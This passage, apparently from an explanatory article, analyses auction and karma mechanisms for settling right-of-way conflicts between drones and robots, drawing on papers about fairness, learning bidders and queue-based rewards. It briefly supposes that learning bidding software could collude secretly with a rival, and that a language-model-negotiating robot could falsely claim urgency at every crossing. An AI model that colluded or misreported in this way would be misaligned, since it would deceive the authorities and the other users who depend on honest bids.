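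| Half of the fleet, urgent 20% of the time | 47.4% | 52.5% |
| Half of the fleet, urgent 50% of the time | 46.2% | 60.0% |

With karma, these vehicles passed slightly less often than the others, probably because winners spent the karma they bid, so frequent high bids used it up faster. So an operator gains nothing by treating every flight as urgent. But an air ambulance, whose flights really are all urgent, would also gain nothing unless the system gave it a larger share of the redistributed karma.

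### Fairness over many encounters

The 2025 paper changes the payment so that all winners pay the lowest winning bid. It also proposes a long-run welfare objective, the Nash product of the agents' average gains compared with never passing. Since this product doesn't depend on the scale an agent uses to measure urgency, agents have no reason to inflate that scale.

Elokda and colleagues prove that a karma equilibrium maximises this product if a balance condition holds. The condition holds, for instance, when passages are so scarce that every vehicle passes only at its own most urgent moments. It may fail when half of all vehicles can pass, as in encounters between two drones. Suppose yielding always costs half of the vehicles €2 each, and costs each of the others €9 in one encounter in eight and €1 in the rest, which also averages €2. With karma, every vehicle passes half of the time. The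 steady vehicles lose €1 per encounter on average and the variable ones lose 50 cents.

The product would be highest if the steady vehicles passed seven times in eight and the variable ones passed only when their cost was €9. The average loss would then be 25 cents for the steady vehicles and 87.5 cents for the variable ones, and the total loss would be a quarter lower. But karma can't produce this division, because the variable vehicles would have a reason to act as if they were urgent more often than they are.

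The American food bank network Feeding America has used a similar system for years. Food banks bid "shares" for donated food, and each evening the network returns the spent shares to all food banks in proportion to the number of clients they serve. On most days, food banks spend only a small part of their shares and save the rest for times when donations are scarce, as the equilibrium analysis would predict. This suggests that people can manage such a budget, but food banks have hours to decide on a bid, while drones on a collision course have far less time.

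### Priority as a reward for past burdens

Instead of using bids, a planner could give more priority to agents that have borne more of the corrections in the past. The valuations in Corbin and colleagues' Robotarium experiment worked roughly like this, since they rose with each encounter. Such a rule gives agents a reason to seek out conflicts that need only small corrections, in order to gain priority.

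Suppose two agents with a = 2 must share 12 units, and the planner awards avoidance credit by the formula from that experiment. With equal histories, each makes 6 units at a cost of 36. If agent 1 first flies into a trivial conflict with a third agent, where it makes 1 unit at a cost of 1, its credit in the main conflict rises from 0.5 to 0.708. Its share of the 12 units then falls to 3.5 and its cost to 12.3, a saving of almost 24 for the added cost of 1. The other agent's cost doubles to 72.

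Counting units of correction instead of encounters makes the trick less profitable but doesn't remove it. Twelve 1-unit corrections cost this agent 12 in total and a single 12-unit correction costs it 144, but both earn the same priority. Counting costs would work better if the planner didn't have to rely on the agents' reports of them.

Karma discourages this trick because yielding earns only what the other agent bids, and nobody bids much in a trivial conflict. But if winners pay the agent that yields, an agent can profit by getting in the way of urgent vehicles. Drone A earned 6 karma in its first meeting for a detour that cost it €1, and an operator could hover an idle drone over a busy route to collect such payments. This can't happen in Elokda and colleagues' model, where agents meet at random. If winners pay into a common pool instead, the reward disappears, since the agent that yields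 gets no more than anyone else.

Priorities can also depend on current urgency. In *FACA* (Singh and Chandra, 2025), robots negotiate through a language model when they predict a collision. In one example, a robot carrying an unstable patient 3.1 kilometres from a hospital gets priority over a robot bringing surgical equipment with 5.8 kilometres to go. The robot with lower priority makes the larger detour. In 100 simulations in which priorities changed along the way, the robots always reached their goals in the order of their final priorities, but they never did so without the language model.

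Singh and Chandra assume that the robots share information honestly. If the robots belonged to competing operators, one could claim to be carrying an unstable patient at every crossing, because winning the argument doesn't use up anything it will need later.

### Do learning bidders become honest?

Operators would probably leave the bidding to software that learns from experience, and it may not learn that honesty is its best strategy. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) studies bidders that start with random bids and then favour whichever bids have earned the most so far at their current valuation. Many standard learning algorithms work this way. The paper proves that such bidders end up bidding honestly in nearly every round of repeated second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest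 bid, and proves the same for VCG auctions of several advertising slots.

Suppose a drone's detour would cost €15. Bidding €20 instead of €15 changes the outcome only if the rival bids between €15 and €20, and the drone then pays more than the detour would cost. Bidding €10 changes the outcome only if the rival bids between €10 and €15, and the drone then makes a detour it could have paid less to avoid. While the rival bids at random, both mistakes happen regularly, so honest bids build up a higher total payoff. They keep this advantage once the rival is honest, because its bids still vary with its costs from round to round.

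If costs never change, honesty loses this advantage. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one bidder always values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. Any two bids between 0.5 and 1 form an equilibrium if the first bidder's is higher, so two operators with constant costs could settle on false bids. For two bidders with ten equally likely valuations, the theorem's formula requires about 5.6 million rounds of random bidding to guarantee that bids will be honest at least 95% of the time in the long run. Feng and colleagues' simulated bidders learned much faster. Bidders that used deep Q-learning, a method based on neural networks, behaved similarly.

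*Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (Ben Mazziane, Mboulou Moutoubi and colleagues, 2026) examines a repeated auction for divisible goods in which each bidder receives a share in proportion to its bid. The researchers prove that bidders reach the only equilibrium under certain learning rules, even if they learn at different speeds. In their simulations, bids could fail to converge to this equilibrium when agents used different rules. This problem matters more for airspace than for a fleet with a single owner, because competing operators are likely to use different software.

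The bidders in Feng and colleagues' theorem respond only to their own valuation and past earnings. Software that also tracks a rival's past actions might learn to collude. Suppose two drones meet repeatedly and bid for the right of way in a second-price auction. Each one's detour cost is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €30, and the authority keeps the payments. If both bid honestly, each operator gains an average of €5 per meeting compared with always yielding. If they secretly take turns, and the one due to yield bids zero, each gains €7.50. But the drone with the higher detour cost then turns half of the time, which raises the average cost of a detour from €10 to €15.

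Each operator can enforce the deal by threatening to return to honest bidding for good if the other breaks it. Breaking the deal gains an operator at most €30 once and then loses it €2.50 per meeting, so it doesn't pay for operators that expect at least 12 more meetings. Spectrum bidders in Germany managed a similar division in two rounds, and drone operators that meet daily have far more opportunities to coordinate. Returning all the payments would make honest bidding worth €10 per meeting to each operator and remove the temptation to collude, but only if the rebates didn't distort the bids.

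Learning software could fail in a different way with karma. If it evaluates each bid only by the result of that encounter, it will give saved karma no value and learn to bid its whole balance every time. It has to learn what karma will be worth later, which depends on how everyone else bids.

### Newcomers, hoarders and visitors

Elokda and colleagues suggest giving every user the average amount of karma at the start. This is fair to real newcomers, but an operator could spend its 10 karma, register the same drone under a new name and receive another 10. If newcomers started with nothing, they would have to yield until they had earned some karma. A non-refundable registration fee worth more than the starting balance would deter false newcomers, but would also bring money back into the system.

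*Credit Fairness* (2026) describes a different mechanism, also named Karma, in which agents earn credits by lending resources to a shared pool and lose them by borrowing. This mechanism can guarantee each agent a fixed fraction of its own resources on demand. A similar guarantee for drones, such as one free passage in every ten encounters, would help newcomers and drones that have run out of karma.

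Hoarding is a problem when agents are extremely patient. In the 2022 model, agents that valued the distant future as much as the present bid 1 when urgent and 0 otherwise, however much karma they had. Many urgent agents then had no karma, and passages were unevenly spread. When only half of the population was patient, that half accumulated karma and passed somewhat more often. Elokda and colleagues corrected the hoarding with a tax of 0.005·k² on a balance of k, which takes 0.5 from an agent with 10 karma and 8 from an agent with 40.

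An agent that will never return has no reason to save karma, so it should always bid its whole balance. If every agent bids this way and winners pay the agent that yields, one agent ends up with all the karma, and coin tosses decide the encounters among the others. Redistributing the payments to all agents instead preserves some turn-taking.

Agents don't have to meet the same partner twice to bid sensibly. A drone that crosses a distant city once could do so if that city accepted the karma the drone uses at home. Elokda and colleagues prove that merging two separate karma economies leaves no user worse off, as long as the merged economy has an equilibrium. They still see reasons to keep some economies apart. For example, people might damage their health by accepting a colder home in exchange for faster travel.

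Kosay, Saltan and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Traffic without Tolls*, doubt that such tokens have much value outside the system that issues them. They propose rewarding or penalising vehicles during the same trip by moving them forward or back in the queue at automated intersections, depending on their route. In simulations of a standard road network, this closed up to 71% of the gap between selfish and ideal traffic. A visiting vehicle gets its reward at once and needs no account. But the method treats all vehicles on a route alike, so a car taking someone to hospital waits as long as one on a sightseeing trip.
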